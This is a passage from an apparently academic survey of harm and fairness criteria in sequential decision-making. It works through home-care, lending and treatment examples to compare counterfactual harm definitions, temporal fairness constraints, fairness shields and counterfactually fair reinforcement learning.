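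That assumption concerns what the same expert would have done in two situations, so no experiment can verify it. Experiments can check a weaker assumption, that removing wrong answers never lowers the experts' success rate. Under this weaker assumption, the earlier figure is only a lower bound. The upper bound adds the cases in which the shortlist contains the right answer but the expert would have missed it alone, because the shortlist might help these experts while misleading an equal number of others.

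### Policies with a limit on harm

Scauda and colleagues seek the policy with the best average outcome among those that keep worst-case harm within a budget. For outcomes such as recovery, they prove that an optimal policy ranks groups of patients by a priority score, which is the average gain from the best treatment divided by the worst-case harm of switching to it. The policy then moves patients directly to the best treatment in that order until the budget runs out.

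The ranking can put the worst-off last. In a numerical example from Scauda and colleagues, switching to the best treatment raises recovery from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group gains more, but its worst-case harm is 15%, compared with 5% in the second. Dividing gain by worst-case harm gives scores of 3.3 and 8, so the second group goes first. If the groups are of equal size and the budget allows harm to 2.5% of the population, the whole second group switches and nobody in the first does. Recovery is then 95% in the second group and 15% in the first. Maximin would give priority to the first group. Scauda and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint protects people whom a change would make worse off, who may not be the people who are already worst off. They also point out that a limit for the population does not protect every subgroup. Limits for each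 subgroup are possible, but the simple ranking would then generally not give the best policy.

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) sets a limit $\alpha$ on the probability that a policy treats a person whom the treatment harms. The method compares each new person with people in a past experiment and treats only those who pass a statistical test. If the experiment assigned treatment at random and the new person comes from the same population, the guarantee holds for any sample size, even if the model of how people respond is wrong. Jin and Egami applied the method to conversations with an AI system designed to reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

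With $\alpha = 0.05$, the expected number of people harmed is at most 50 in every thousand people, treated or not. A policy that treats only a tenth of the population could therefore harm half of those it treats and still meet the guarantee, and everyone harmed could belong to one group.

Neither paper deals with sequences of decisions. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the definition of harm to an MDP. Its first example has four patients who can each have surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery the first time and medication the second gives 29 and halves the harm.

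Their harm rate is the share of people in a given state who do worse under an action than under a reference action. They either subtract a multiple of it from the reward as a penalty or limit its expected discounted total. They show that a policy that is best under a given penalty is also best under some limit, but the reverse can fail, as in the coin-toss example.

The harm rate compares only outcomes at the current step, and later effects enter only through the reward. An operation that causes one bad month and then ten good years counts as harmful in that month, and a drug that brings relief now but addiction later does not count as harmful when the doctor prescribes it.

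To get a single figure instead of a range, Li and colleagues assume a particular correlation between a person's outcomes under the two actions. For example, if outcomes are normally distributed and an action improves the average by one standard deviation, it harms 24% of people when the correlation is 0 but about 1% when the correlation is 0.9. Nobody can determine the correct correlation from data, so Li and colleagues recommend trying several values.

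They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With a correlation of 0 and a strong penalty, the outcome fell to 5.10 and the harm rate to 6.5%. The harm rate of the policy that ignored harm is the same for every correlation they tried, although their formula makes it depend on the correlation. This suggests they varied the correlation when training the policies but not when evaluating them, so the uncertainty about harm is probably larger than their results indicate.

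### The default action and preemption

The counterfactual comparative account can count a mere failure to help as harm. Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Alice harmed him. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is not giving him the clubs, so her decision does no harm. If Alice worked in a golf shop and Bob had already paid, the default would be handing them over, and keeping them would harm him.

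The same reasoning distinguishes a doctor from a passer-by. If guidelines require treatment 1 and a doctor gives nothing, the expected harm is 0.3, the share of patients whom the treatment would have saved. A passer-by who gives nothing does no harm, because nobody expected them to treat the patient. The patient's prospects are the same in both cases, so the difference in harm comes entirely from the doctor's duty to treat.

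In the home-care example, whether the policy causes unequal harm depends on the default. When everyone in need has the same chance of a visit, the shortage described earlier puts 6% of group 0 and 4% of group 1 in hospital. The policy harms nobody if the default is no visits, but if the default is a visit for everyone in need, it harms all of these people, and the groups' rates of harm differ by two percentage points.

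A third possible default is the existing policy, which Scauda and colleagues use as their baseline. This default protects the advantages people already have. Suppose the authority has visits for 20% of the population and has always given them to the people in need in group 1. It now wants to give everyone in need the same 40% chance of a visit. In group 1, 40% of people are in need. Of these, 60% lose their visits, and half of those who lose them go to hospital, so the reform harms $0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 12\%$ of the group. It keeps 12% of group 0 out of hospital and harms nobody there. A 5% limit on harm in each group would block the reform, even though the reform ends open discrimination and leaves the total number in hospital unchanged.

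Preemption raises a different problem. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have, Bob would have lost them anyway, so the simple comparison implies that Alice did not harm him. Richens and colleagues deal with this by measuring harm along chosen causal paths, as with path-specific effects. If they leave out the path through Eve's decision, the comparison is with a case in which Bob keeps his clubs, so Alice's theft harmed him.

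Richens and colleagues concede that no single choice of paths suits every case. In one story, a thief takes one dollar from Bob and so prevents another thief from taking two. In another, Bob is about to be tortured to death, and a distant onlooker who cannot rescue him shoots him to spare him the pain. The two stories have the same causal structure, but most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and the onlooker did not. To match both judgements, Richens and colleagues leave out the path through the second thief and include the path through the torturer. The modeller has to make that moral judgement before calculating anything.

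### A rival definition with a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to this freedom. They replace the default action with a default utility, $d$, which is the level of welfare a person could reasonably expect, and they use a formal theory of actual causation. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The person's utility is below $d$.
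2. Some other action would have led to a better outcome, if one is allowed to hold some of the other variables at the values they actually had.

Allowing variables to be held fixed deals with preemption. If we hold fixed the fact that Eve did not steal the clubs and remove Alice's theft, Bob keeps them, so Alice harmed him. The first condition deals with failure to benefit, because Bob had no reason to expect a gift. It also allows for local customs. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but perhaps not in Europe.

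Strict harm adds a third condition, that the alternative action would not have led to a worse outcome than the actual one when nothing is held fixed. Beckers and colleagues apply it to a self-driving car that swerves into a fence to avoid a stationary vehicle and injures its driver, Bob. Doing nothing would have injured Bob more severely, so if that was the only alternative, the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered to safety. Adding this option to the model makes the harm strict. The definition makes clear that the two sides disagree about which options the car had, but it does not settle that dispute.

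Beckers and colleagues also argue that a default action can hide harm. For example, a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor's action matches the default, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and does not have to be the morally right action. Anyone asking whether the drug harmed the patient should compare it with no drug.

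In their main counterexample, a soldier is drowning in a river while two enemy marksmen watch. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first marksman did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the rival definition implies that the officer harmed him. But he would have died whatever the officer did.

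The rival definition also compares an action with every alternative. Treatment 1 fails 20% of patients, and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those, so treatment 1 harms 16% of all patients. Treatment 2 kills 20%, and treatment 1 would have saved 80% of those, so treatment 2 also harms 16%. Any default utility above that of death gives the same figures. The definition therefore does not distinguish the treatments unless the model leaves one out of the options. The default action is more useful for a regulator comparing each drug with no treatment, but comparison with the best alternative may be fairer for a doctor who could have known which drug would work.

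*Quantifying Harm* allows separate defaults for harm and benefit. A waiter who usually receives tips of 15% to 20% might count a tip below 15% as a harm, a tip above 20% as a benefit, and anything between as neither. Because changes within that range are not counted, benefit minus harm no longer equals the change in welfare.

### Fairness among people whom a decision would affect alike

Other criteria compare groups by how a decision would affect each person in them. Nilforoshan and colleagues distinguish these criteria from those that limit the effect of the protected attribute. Let $Y(1)$ be a person's outcome if the decision is favourable and $Y(0)$ the outcome if it is not.

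Counterfactual equalized odds requires the decision $D$ to be independent of group among people with the same $Y(1)$, written $D \perp G \mid Y(1)$. A college satisfies it if applicants who would graduate if admitted have the same admission rate in every group, and so do applicants who would not graduate. Principal fairness requires independence among people with the same values of both $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$, written $D \perp G \mid Y(0), Y(1)$. It therefore separates applicants who would graduate only if this college admitted them from those who would graduate whether or not it admitted them. Conditional principal fairness further limits the comparison to people who share certain recorded characteristics. A related criterion, counterfactual predictive parity, requires the share of refused applicants who would have graduated if admitted to be the same in each group.

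The table applies three of the criteria to home-care policies A and B and to a lottery. As before, half of the people in need go to hospital if they get no home visits, and none do if they get them.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual equalized odds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Principal fairness | No | No | Yes |
| Principal fairness among people with the same need | Yes | No | Yes |

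Everyone does equally well with visits, so counterfactual equalized odds requires the same visit rate in both groups. Only policy A violates this. Principal fairness divides people into those whom visits would keep out of hospital and those who would stay out anyway. Policy B fails because it visits five sixths of the first kind in group 0 and all of them in group 1. Policy A visits all of the first kind in both groups, but fails because it visits 43% of the second kind in group 0 and 25% in group 1. These rates differ because the authority cannot tell which people in need would stay out of hospital without a visit, and group 0 has more people in need. Comparing only people with the same need removes the difference.

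The two main criteria also require different information. A trial that assigns visits at random can show how people with a given record do when they receive visits, which is enough to check counterfactual equalized odds. Principal fairness depends on the same person's outcomes with and without visits, so checking it raises the same difficulty as measuring harm.

Neither criterion limits harm or requires it to be equal across groups. A hospital that gives everyone treatment 2 satisfies both, since the decision is the same for all. If 5% of group 0 and 15% of group 1 are fatally allergic to the treatment but would have survived untreated, the share of people who die because they were treated is three times as large in group 1 as in group 0.

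## When a fairness constraint has to hold

A limit on a gap between people, whether in visits, health or harm, must also specify when to measure the gap. Calling a policy fair could mean that it is fair at every step, on average over a trajectory, at any moment given what has happened so far, or in the long run, once the process settles.

### Four readings of one limit

Take again the care worker who each week can either visit one of two people, which is worth 1 to that person, or phone both, which is worth 0.1 to each. Let $\Delta_t = R_{1,t} - R_{2,t}$ be the gap between their rewards in week $t$. Leaving chance aside for now, the four readings are:

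- At every step: $|\Delta_t| \le d$ for every $t$.
- On average over the trajectory: $\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} |\Delta_t| \le d$.
- At any moment, given the history: $\left|\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Delta_k\right| \le b$ for every $t$.
- In the steady state: $\left|\sum_s \mu_\pi(s)\, \Delta_\pi(s)\right| \le d$, where $\mu_\pi(s)$ is the long-run share of time that the process spends in state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $\Delta_\pi(s)$ is the expected gap in that state.

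The table applies the readings to five schedules, with $d = 0.5$ and $b = 2$. The first three readings cover the first 20 weeks, and the last covers the schedule if it continues forever.

| Schedule | Every step | Average | Any moment | Steady state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the two people in turn | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Visit the first person every fourth week, otherwise phone both | No | Yes | No | Yes |
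| Phone both, with a longer call worth 0.4 to the first person | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Visit the first person for 15 weeks, then phone both | No | No | No | Yes |
| Phone both for 20 weeks, then always visit the first person | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the threshold is the same, a schedule that meets the constraint at every step also meets it on average, because an average cannot exceed the largest value. The longer phone calls fail only the third reading, because their gap of 0.3 a week adds up to more than 2 in the seventh week.

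### Two versions in SCALES

Balakrishnan and colleagues compared the first two readings in a second version of their healthcare simulation. At each of ten steps, a government decided whether to subsidise care for two people, whose health then changed according to the decision. The disparity was the difference between the two people's benefits, and the threshold was 4. A policy without a fairness constraint exceeded the threshold. A policy with a limit at every step kept the disparity below 4 throughout, while a policy with a limit on the average kept the average below 4 but let the disparity exceed 4 at some steps.

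The two printed measures are

$$\max_t\, \Delta_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{10}\sum_t \Delta_t$$

where $\Delta_t$ is now the first person's benefit minus the second's. The paper takes the absolute value only after computing the maximum or the average, which is too late. If the gap is $+10$ at five steps and $-10$ at the other five, the average is 0 and the policy passes. If the gap is $-10$ at one step and 0 at the other nine, the maximum is 0, so the policy passes the test that was supposed to cover every step. In fact, the printed maximum detects a gap in the second person's favour only if that gap reaches the threshold at all ten steps.

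Taking absolute values first repairs both measures:

$$\max_t\, |\Delta_t| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{10}\sum_t |\Delta_t|$$

The first example now has an average of 10 and the second a maximum of 10, so both policies fail. The paper reports that the absolute disparity stayed below 4 at every step under the per-step policy, which therefore also meets the corrected condition. The figure reported for the other policy is an average of signed differences, so that policy's typical gap may have been larger than that figure.

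The corrected average is an ordinary cost in a constrained MDP without discounting. A maximum is not a sum of costs, so to constrain it a designer can treat absolute gaps above 4 like the forbidden states described earlier, giving each a cost of 1 and setting the threshold to zero.

For the average, choosing between signed and absolute differences raises the same moral question as maximin over time. Using the signed average assumes that later benefits to one person can make up for earlier benefits to another. Philosophers call this the complete lives view, and on it a large inequality at a particular time is not necessarily unjust. McKerlie's *Equality and Time* contrasts it with the "simultaneous segments view", which adds up the inequality at each time and does not compensate for past inequality. If the care worker has visited the first person for ten weeks, visiting the second person for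 the next ten would bring the signed total back to 0 but raise the sum of absolute gaps from 10 to 20. Phoning both people instead would leave that sum at 10.

In *Equality of when?*, Galanis and Veneziani add a third principle, corresponding segments egalitarianism, which compares people at the same stage of life. An authority that visits only people over 80 treats everyone who reaches that age alike, even though it treats old and young unequally every year. None of the four readings captures this principle, so a designer who wanted to enforce it would have to compare people of the same age at different steps.

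### Whose turn it is

A limit on the running total is a problem for the standard model. If the two people's circumstances are the same every week, the state does not record whom the care worker visited last. A policy that depends only on the state must then use the same probabilities every week, and if it schedules a visit every week, the most even-handed choice is to toss a coin each time. With coin tosses, the gap in visits would stay within 2 for all 20 weeks in only about 7.5% of trajectories. If the policy instead tracks whose turn it is, the gap never exceeds 1.

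Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, call fairness of this kind non-Markovian because judging it requires the history, not just the latest step. They describe two ways to deliver 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses by the end, but under the first, B is 40,000 behind after two months, which could cost lives if the disease is spreading. An assessor who looks only at the end cannot tell the plans apart. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also define periodic fairness (assessed every month, for instance), anytime fairness (assessed at every step) and bounded fairness (assessed whenever some event occurs, such as the delivery of another million doses).

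The remedy, as with the running totals for maximin, is to add a memory $m_t$ to the state and update it by a fixed rule,

$$m_{t+1} = \phi(m_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The pair $(s_t, m_t)$ then contains what the assessor needs to know about the past. If the fairness score is a sum of per-step scores, a planner can treat it as a reward and solve an ordinary MDP. If the assessor reviews weekly decisions once a month, the memory also needs a counter to show when the next assessment is due.

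How much memory this takes depends on the fairness measure. Alamdari and colleagues prove that finite memory is enough only if the measure of how each person is doing has finitely many possible values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute it by reading the history. A record of whose turn it is meets both conditions, but a running total that can grow without limit does not.

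A strict limit can itself keep the memory small. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which studies budgets that a program must never exceed, adds the cumulative cost to the state and keeps only the combinations of state and cost that a permitted policy could reach. The paper proves that the general problem is computationally hard, but this method makes many cases manageable. In the care worker's case, a limit of 2 on the gap in visits leaves only five values to remember, from $-2$ to $2$, because the policy may never make a visit that would take the gap beyond 2.

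Storing everyone's total takes more memory. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) shows that the number of values the state must distinguish grows in proportion to the horizon for each person, and exponentially with the number of people. Kumar and Yeoh trained a program to give out two items at each step among ten people, two of whom consistently gained more from the items than the others. With full totals in its state, the program learned fair policies in runs of up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps, it did no better than a program without memory.

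Their solution is to let old benefits fade:

$$Z_{i,t} = \gamma_p Z_{i,t-1} + R_{i,t}$$

Here $Z_{i,t}$ is the discounted total of person $i$'s past benefits, and $\gamma_p$ is the discount factor. If no single benefit exceeds $R_{\max}$, $Z_{i,t}$ never exceeds $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma_p)$, however long the process runs. A benefit loses half its weight after about 7 steps when $\gamma_p = 0.9$, and after about 69 when $\gamma_p = 0.99$. Programs that discounted past benefits still learned fair policies at 10,000 steps, although maximin needed a higher $\gamma_p$ than Nash welfare, which multiplies people's totals together.

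Kumar and Yeoh justify letting the memory of past allocations fade by citing evidence that people care less about distant events. That evidence concerns how people judge fairness, and it does not show that someone who went without last year has lost their claim. With weekly decisions and $\gamma_p = 0.9$, a visit a year ago counts for only 0.4% of a visit today. But full memory can be unfair too. In one of their examples, Alice is the only recipient for ten steps and then Bob joins. A program with full memory gives everything to Bob until he has caught up, although Alice took nothing from him while he was absent.

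If the constraint depends only on the gaps between people's totals, the program can also save memory by subtracting the smallest total from each one. Alamdari and colleagues used this kind of memory in a simulation of lending. Four applicants, two from each of two groups, asked for loans over 40 steps. The fairness score at each step was the negative of the difference between the number of loans each group had received so far. In a second simulation, a shop gave out one doughnut at a time to five customers who were not always at the counter.

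For each real step, their learning algorithm, FairQCM, works out what would have happened if the memory had held something else, and learns from both. Unlike most counterfactuals, these need no uncertain causal assumptions, because the memory doesn't affect the customers and the designer knows the rule that updates it. In both of Alamdari and colleagues' simulations, FairQCM achieved higher fairness scores than the other learning methods. In the lending simulation, every method also reached the bank's target of a 10% profit margin. Both simulations were very small, so they show that the method speeds up learning but not that it would work for a whole population.

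### Fairness in the long run

Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, look for a fixed policy that leads a population to a fair state and keeps it there. If $\mu^g$ is the distribution of, say, credit scores in group $g$, and $P^g_\pi$ contains the group's transition probabilities under policy $\pi$, the target has to satisfy

$$\mu^g = \mu^g P^g_\pi$$

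for each group, so that another step leaves the distribution unchanged. The designer then limits unfairness in this steady state, for instance by requiring people who would repay a loan to have nearly the same chance of getting one in both groups.

The population approaches the same steady state from any starting point if every state can be reached from every other and the process is not locked into a fixed cycle. The schedule of alternating visits is locked into such a cycle, so the weekly gap keeps switching between $+1$ and $-1$ even though its long-run average is zero.

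The guarantee does not include a deadline. Suppose the authority in the home-care example follows policy A, which visits exactly those in need. Each year, in both groups, a share $r$ of the people in need recover and the same share of the others come to need care. Need then approaches 50% in both groups, so the visit rates converge. The gap between them starts at 20 percentage points and is multiplied by $1 - 2r$ each year. If $r$ is 25%, the gap is below one point after 5 years, but if $r$ is 5%, this takes 29 years.

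Rateike and colleagues criticise methods that sacrifice present fairness for a later goal, because "individuals may experience harm today", but acknowledge that their own policy may also be unfair before it reaches the steady state. In a simulation based on the COMPAS data, they allowed a gap of 0.01 between groups. When the program was given the transition probabilities, the gap was 0.0089 in the steady state and added up to 3.31 over 200 steps. If the gap had been at its steady-state level throughout, the total would have been 1.78, so almost half of the unfairness came from the transition. When the program estimated the probabilities from past data, the gap in the steady state was about 0.07, seven times the limit, so people would go through an unfair transition without getting the fairness it was meant to bring.

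As a remedy, Rateike and colleagues propose combining the policy with short-term help, such as subsidies. A single subsidy changes people's present circumstances but not the transition probabilities, so the steady state stays the same, though the path there can become fairer or less fair. In simulated lending, a one-off change at step 3 made one population fair from step 7 onwards but moved another further from fairness. Advising refused applicants on how to qualify changed the transition probabilities, and therefore the steady state. The approval rate among people likely to repay rose from about 81% to 94%.

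In practice, a step can last years. According to the paper, students usually graduate three to six years after admission, so even at three years a step, step 7 would be 21 years away. The people refused at the start may never benefit from later fairness, so the delay is harder to defend than asking one person to wait their turn.

### Discounting unfairness

Because a constrained MDP discounts costs as well as rewards, early unfairness counts for more than later unfairness. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a gap of 10 at the first of ten steps adds 10 to the discounted total, but the same gap at the last step adds only $10 \times 0.9^9 \approx 3.9$. A limit of 4 on the total would therefore forbid the first gap and allow the second.

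Over an infinite horizon, discounting can hide permanent unfairness. A policy with no gap for 44 steps and a gap of 1 at every step after that has a discounted cost of

$$\frac{0.9^{44}}{1 - 0.9} \approx 0.097$$

It would meet a limit of 0.1 but fail any steady-state limit below 1. The discount makes sense if it represents the chance that the programme will still be running. Otherwise, later victims count for less only because they are harmed later.

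*Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by limiting the expected total disparity over a fixed number of steps, without discounting. Disparity is proportional to the square of the gap between groups, so gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel. Squaring also gives large gaps more weight, so a gap of 20 percentage points at one step adds as much to the total as a gap of 10 points at each of four steps.

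Yin and colleagues train one of their learning programs with a penalty that puts more weight on disparity at later steps, the reverse of the usual discounting. At step $t$ of $H$, disparity has weight $t/H$ and prediction error has the remaining weight. With 150 steps, the weight on disparity rises from less than 1% at the first step to 100% at the last. This is meant to allow some unfairness early on, because strict fairness at each step can lead a population to a worse long-run state. In one simulation, a program that penalised only the current gap in acceptance rates produced larger gaps over time, while the programs that optimised for long-run outcomes raised the share of qualified people in both groups. Yin and colleagues concede that early violations may be hard to justify to the people affected, especially since the guarantees for their main algorithm depend on assumptions that may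 not hold.

### Expected and actual fairness

Once chance enters, each reading also needs a rule for combining trajectories. Let $T = \sum_t \Delta_t$ be the total gap at the end. A limit $b$ could mean any of

$$|\mathbb{E}[T]| \le b, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|T| \le b, \qquad |T| \le b \;\text{ on every trajectory}$$

and each condition is stricter than the one before. The single coin toss from the maximin example, with the winner now getting all 20 weekly visits, meets the first condition even with $b = 0$, but $\mathbb{E}\,|T|$ is 20.

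The second condition still allows extreme cases if they are rare. A policy that alternates visits 95% of the time, and otherwise visits the same person for all 20 weeks, has $\mathbb{E}\,|T| = 1$. But a limit of 1 guarantees that a gap of 20 occurs in at most 5% of trajectories. Alamdari and colleagues score a policy in this second way, by averaging the fairness scores of its trajectories. In SCALES, the general constraint is on an expectation, but the two measures of disparity in the second case study don't include an expectation, so the paper doesn't specify which condition the designer should impose.

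Some researchers require the limit to hold on every trajectory. *Fairness Shields* (2024) describes a program, called a shield, that checks a classifier's recommendations and overrides some of them. The shield must ensure that every possible trajectory $\tau$ has bias $\varphi(\tau) \le \kappa$, either after a fixed number of decisions or at regular intervals. Among the shields that achieve this, the designer chooses the one with the lowest expected penalty for changing decisions.

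Such a guarantee still depends on the period over which the shield measures bias. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the same method, gives an example in which 50% of group A and 35% of group B are accepted in the first 1,000 decisions. A shield that takes the past into account could then allow acceptance rates of 50% and 72% in the next 1,000. If each group has the same number of applicants in both periods, the overall rates are 50% and 53.5%. The overall gap is only 3.5 points, but the gaps within the two periods are 15 and 22 points in opposite directions, and the people refused in the first period are not the ones accepted in the second.

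*Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) criticises earlier shields for switching abruptly between full intervention and none, and for giving no long-term guarantee. With abrupt switching, an applicant's chances could depend on how close the running record was to the bound when they applied. The paper distinguishes running fairness, which concerns the record so far, from limit fairness, which concerns the long run. An auditor can prove from a finite record that a program has violated a running bound, but not that it has violated a bound on the long-run average, since later decisions could still bring the average back within the bound.

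## Effects of group membership that build up over time

A policy can treat two groups fairly at every decision and still leave one worse off later, because each decision changes the circumstances of the people who return for the next. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) gave an early formal account of this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their model, a bank lends to two groups. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, so lending can raise, lower or leave unchanged each group's average score.

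An invented example shows how equal lending rates can cause a decline. The bank earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. A borrower's score rises by 50 points after repayment and falls by 100 after default. The smaller of the two groups contains three kinds of applicant:

| Share of the group | Chance of repaying | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
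| 20% | 0.9 | $+0.5$ | $+35$ |
| 20% | 0.7 | $-0.5$ | $+5$ |
| 60% | 0.5 | $-1.5$ | $-25$ |

A bank that only wants profit lends to the first kind, and the group's average score rises by 7 points. If it also lent to the second kind, the average would rise by 8. Now suppose a rule requires equal lending rates for both groups. Nine in ten customers belong to the larger group, where the bank profitably lends to 80%. The cheapest way to comply is to lend to 80% of the smaller group too, including many people whom the loan will probably leave worse off. The smaller group's average score then falls by 2 points.

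*The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) summarises the result as a warning about fairness measures that ignore time, especially equal selection rates. But such measures can also help. In Hu and Chen's work on the labour market, which Liu and colleagues cite, equal hiring rates for temporary jobs lead to equal outcomes in permanent ones. The effect of a constraint depends on how people change after a decision.

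### A second step for home care

So far the home-care example has had one decision per person. Suppose the authority follows policy A, which visits exactly those in need, and then reassesses the same people. A visit ends a person's need with probability 0.5 in group 0 and 0.75 in group 1, and nothing else changes.

| | Need before | Chance that a visit ends need | Need after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
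| Group 1 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.1 |

Both groups are better off, but the gap between them is still 0.2. No decision used group membership, and everybody in need got a visit.

Half of the remaining gap arises because visits work better in group 1. If they worked only as well there as in group 0, 20% of group 1 would still need care instead of 10%. The other half remains from the initial gap, when the share of people needing care was 20 percentage points higher in group 0. Visits that work half the time reduce that difference to 10 points.

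This split starts from group 1, and starting from group 0 gives a different one. If visits worked as well in group 0 as in group 1, need in group 0 would fall to 0.15 instead of 0.3, so the visits would account for 0.15 of the gap and inherited need for only 0.05. Group 0 both inherits more need and has less effective visits, and these two disadvantages multiply. The starting point determines whether the extra 0.05 is attributed to inherited need or to the visits.

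### Unfair dynamics

*What Hides behind Unfairness?* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the term "dynamics fairness" to describe whether the environment, rather than the decisions, contributes to a gap between groups. An environment has dynamics fairness if the causal graph has no arrow from group to the reward or to the next state. The home-care example lacks it because group affects how well a visit works.

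To measure a violation, they use the direct effect of group on the next state $S'$:

$$DE = \sum_{s,a}\Big(\mathbb{E}[S' \mid g', s, a] - \mathbb{E}[S' \mid g, s, a]\Big)\, P(s,a \mid g)$$

The formula keeps the states and actions of group $g$ and replaces only its dynamics with those of group $g'$. With $g=1$ and $g'=0$, it gives $0.4 \times (0.5 - 0.25) = 0.1$, as above. Replacing $S'$ with the reward in the formula gives the direct effect on reward.

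Deng and colleagues use these effects to explain the "well-being gap", the total effect of group membership on people's expected future reward. The gap can come from existing differences between the groups, from the decisions or from the environment. If the environment's dynamics are fair and the groups start out equal, the decisions cause the whole gap.

A nonzero direct effect proves that the dynamics are unfair, but a zero effect does not prove that they are fair. Suppose one in six healthy people in group 1 comes to need care at the second step, and none in group 0 do. The effects of group 1's better response to visits and its higher risk of falling ill then cancel out, so the formula gives zero. In this example, an auditor could detect the unfairness by starting from group 0 instead, which gives $-0.083$.

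Deng and colleagues conclude that when the dynamics are unfair, equal long-term well-being requires treating the groups differently. Their planning program, InsightFair, estimates the direct effects of group membership as it learns and allows different treatment if it finds that the dynamics are unfair. Otherwise, it gives both groups the same actions once their states are nearly equal.

In a simulated test, an agent sends resources to two places that suffer incidents such as rat infestations. The estimated direct effects were close to zero when the two places had the same dynamics, and they grew with the advantage given to one of them. In an unfair environment, InsightFair reduced the well-being gap considerably and performed slightly worse at the task than a planner that ignored fairness. A variant that forced the two places into similar states also reduced the gap, but it left the better-off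 place worse off.

### Counterfactual fairness over many decisions

Dynamics fairness is a property of the environment, while counterfactual fairness is a requirement on the policy. Extending counterfactual fairness from one decision to many is difficult because group membership may have affected a person's state last month, which affected last month's decision, which affected the person's state today.

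Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, define the requirement for a contextual MDP. Let $h_t$ be everything recorded about a person up to step $t$: their group $g$ and their past states, actions and rewards. Let $\bar U_t(h_t)$ be the background factors inferred from that record. A decision rule is counterfactually fair at step $t$ if

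$$P\left(A_t^{G \leftarrow g'}(\bar U_t(h_t)) = a\right) = P\left(A_t^{G \leftarrow g}(\bar U_t(h_t)) = a\right)$$

for every action $a$ and every other group $g'$. The counterfactual changes the person's group from the beginning and recomputes their states up to today, but it keeps their past actions as they were.

To find policies that meet this condition, Wang and colleagues replace the state with a list of the states the person would be in under each value of the protected attribute:

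$$\tilde S_t = \left(S_t^{G \leftarrow 0},\; S_t^{G \leftarrow 1}\right)$$

The list contains the person's actual state and the counterfactual state they would have had in the other group. If the person had belonged to that group, the two states would have swapped roles, but the list would have been the same. Every policy that uses only the list is therefore counterfactually fair, because changing the person's group does not change the policy's input.

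Suppose, for example, that reported pain in the first week averages 6 in group 0 and 4 in group 1. A patient in group 1 reports 4, which is average for her group, so she would have reported 6 in group 0. Her list is $(6, 4)$. She gets a live call. In this invented model, the expected score a week later is

$$0.5\,s + 2 - g - a$$

where $s$ is this week's score and $a$ is 1 after a live call. For her this is $2 + 2 - 1 - 1 = 2$, but she reports 3, so her background factor for the week is $+1$. In group 0 her expected score would have been $3 + 2 - 0 - 1 = 4$, and adding the same factor gives 5. Her new list is $(5, 3)$. A patient in group 0 with the same background factors and the same call would report 5 and have the same list.

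The calculation has to proceed week by week because the second week's counterfactual score depends on the first week's. A program that uses the method must therefore store each patient's previous list.

Wang and colleagues also prove that if the transition probabilities do not change over time, at least one of the best policies based on lists uses only the latest list. The lists behave like the states of an ordinary MDP, so existing learning algorithms can find such a policy. The algorithm maximises an average of the rewards the person would have received in each group, weighted by the groups' shares of the population, rather than the observed reward.

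### Whether earlier discrimination drops out

Because the definition keeps past actions fixed, it can overlook the effects of earlier discrimination. Suppose a firm has trained only men and now adopts a rule that promotes only trained workers. The definition compares an untrained woman with an untrained man. The rule promotes neither, so it is counterfactually fair, even though she would have been trained and promoted if she had been a man.

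Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers only unfairness from the present decision onwards, since nobody can undo past actions. They also object to letting past actions change in the counterfactual, because whether a new policy counted as fair would then depend on the old one. But anyone who wants to repair past discrimination has to ask what the old policy would have done in the counterfactual. Sometimes this can be known, as in PowerED, where a program made the earlier decisions.

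Their supplement gives a stricter definition, under which the decision must have the same distribution for every group and every possible sequence of past actions. The firm's new rule fails this test, as does any rule that responds to the results of earlier decisions. A patient who has had ten live calls would have to get the same treatment as if she had had none. Wang and colleagues note that this version lowers the best achievable reward. A definition aimed at past discrimination would fall between these two definitions and change only the past actions that group membership had influenced.

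### From equal shifts to equal ranks

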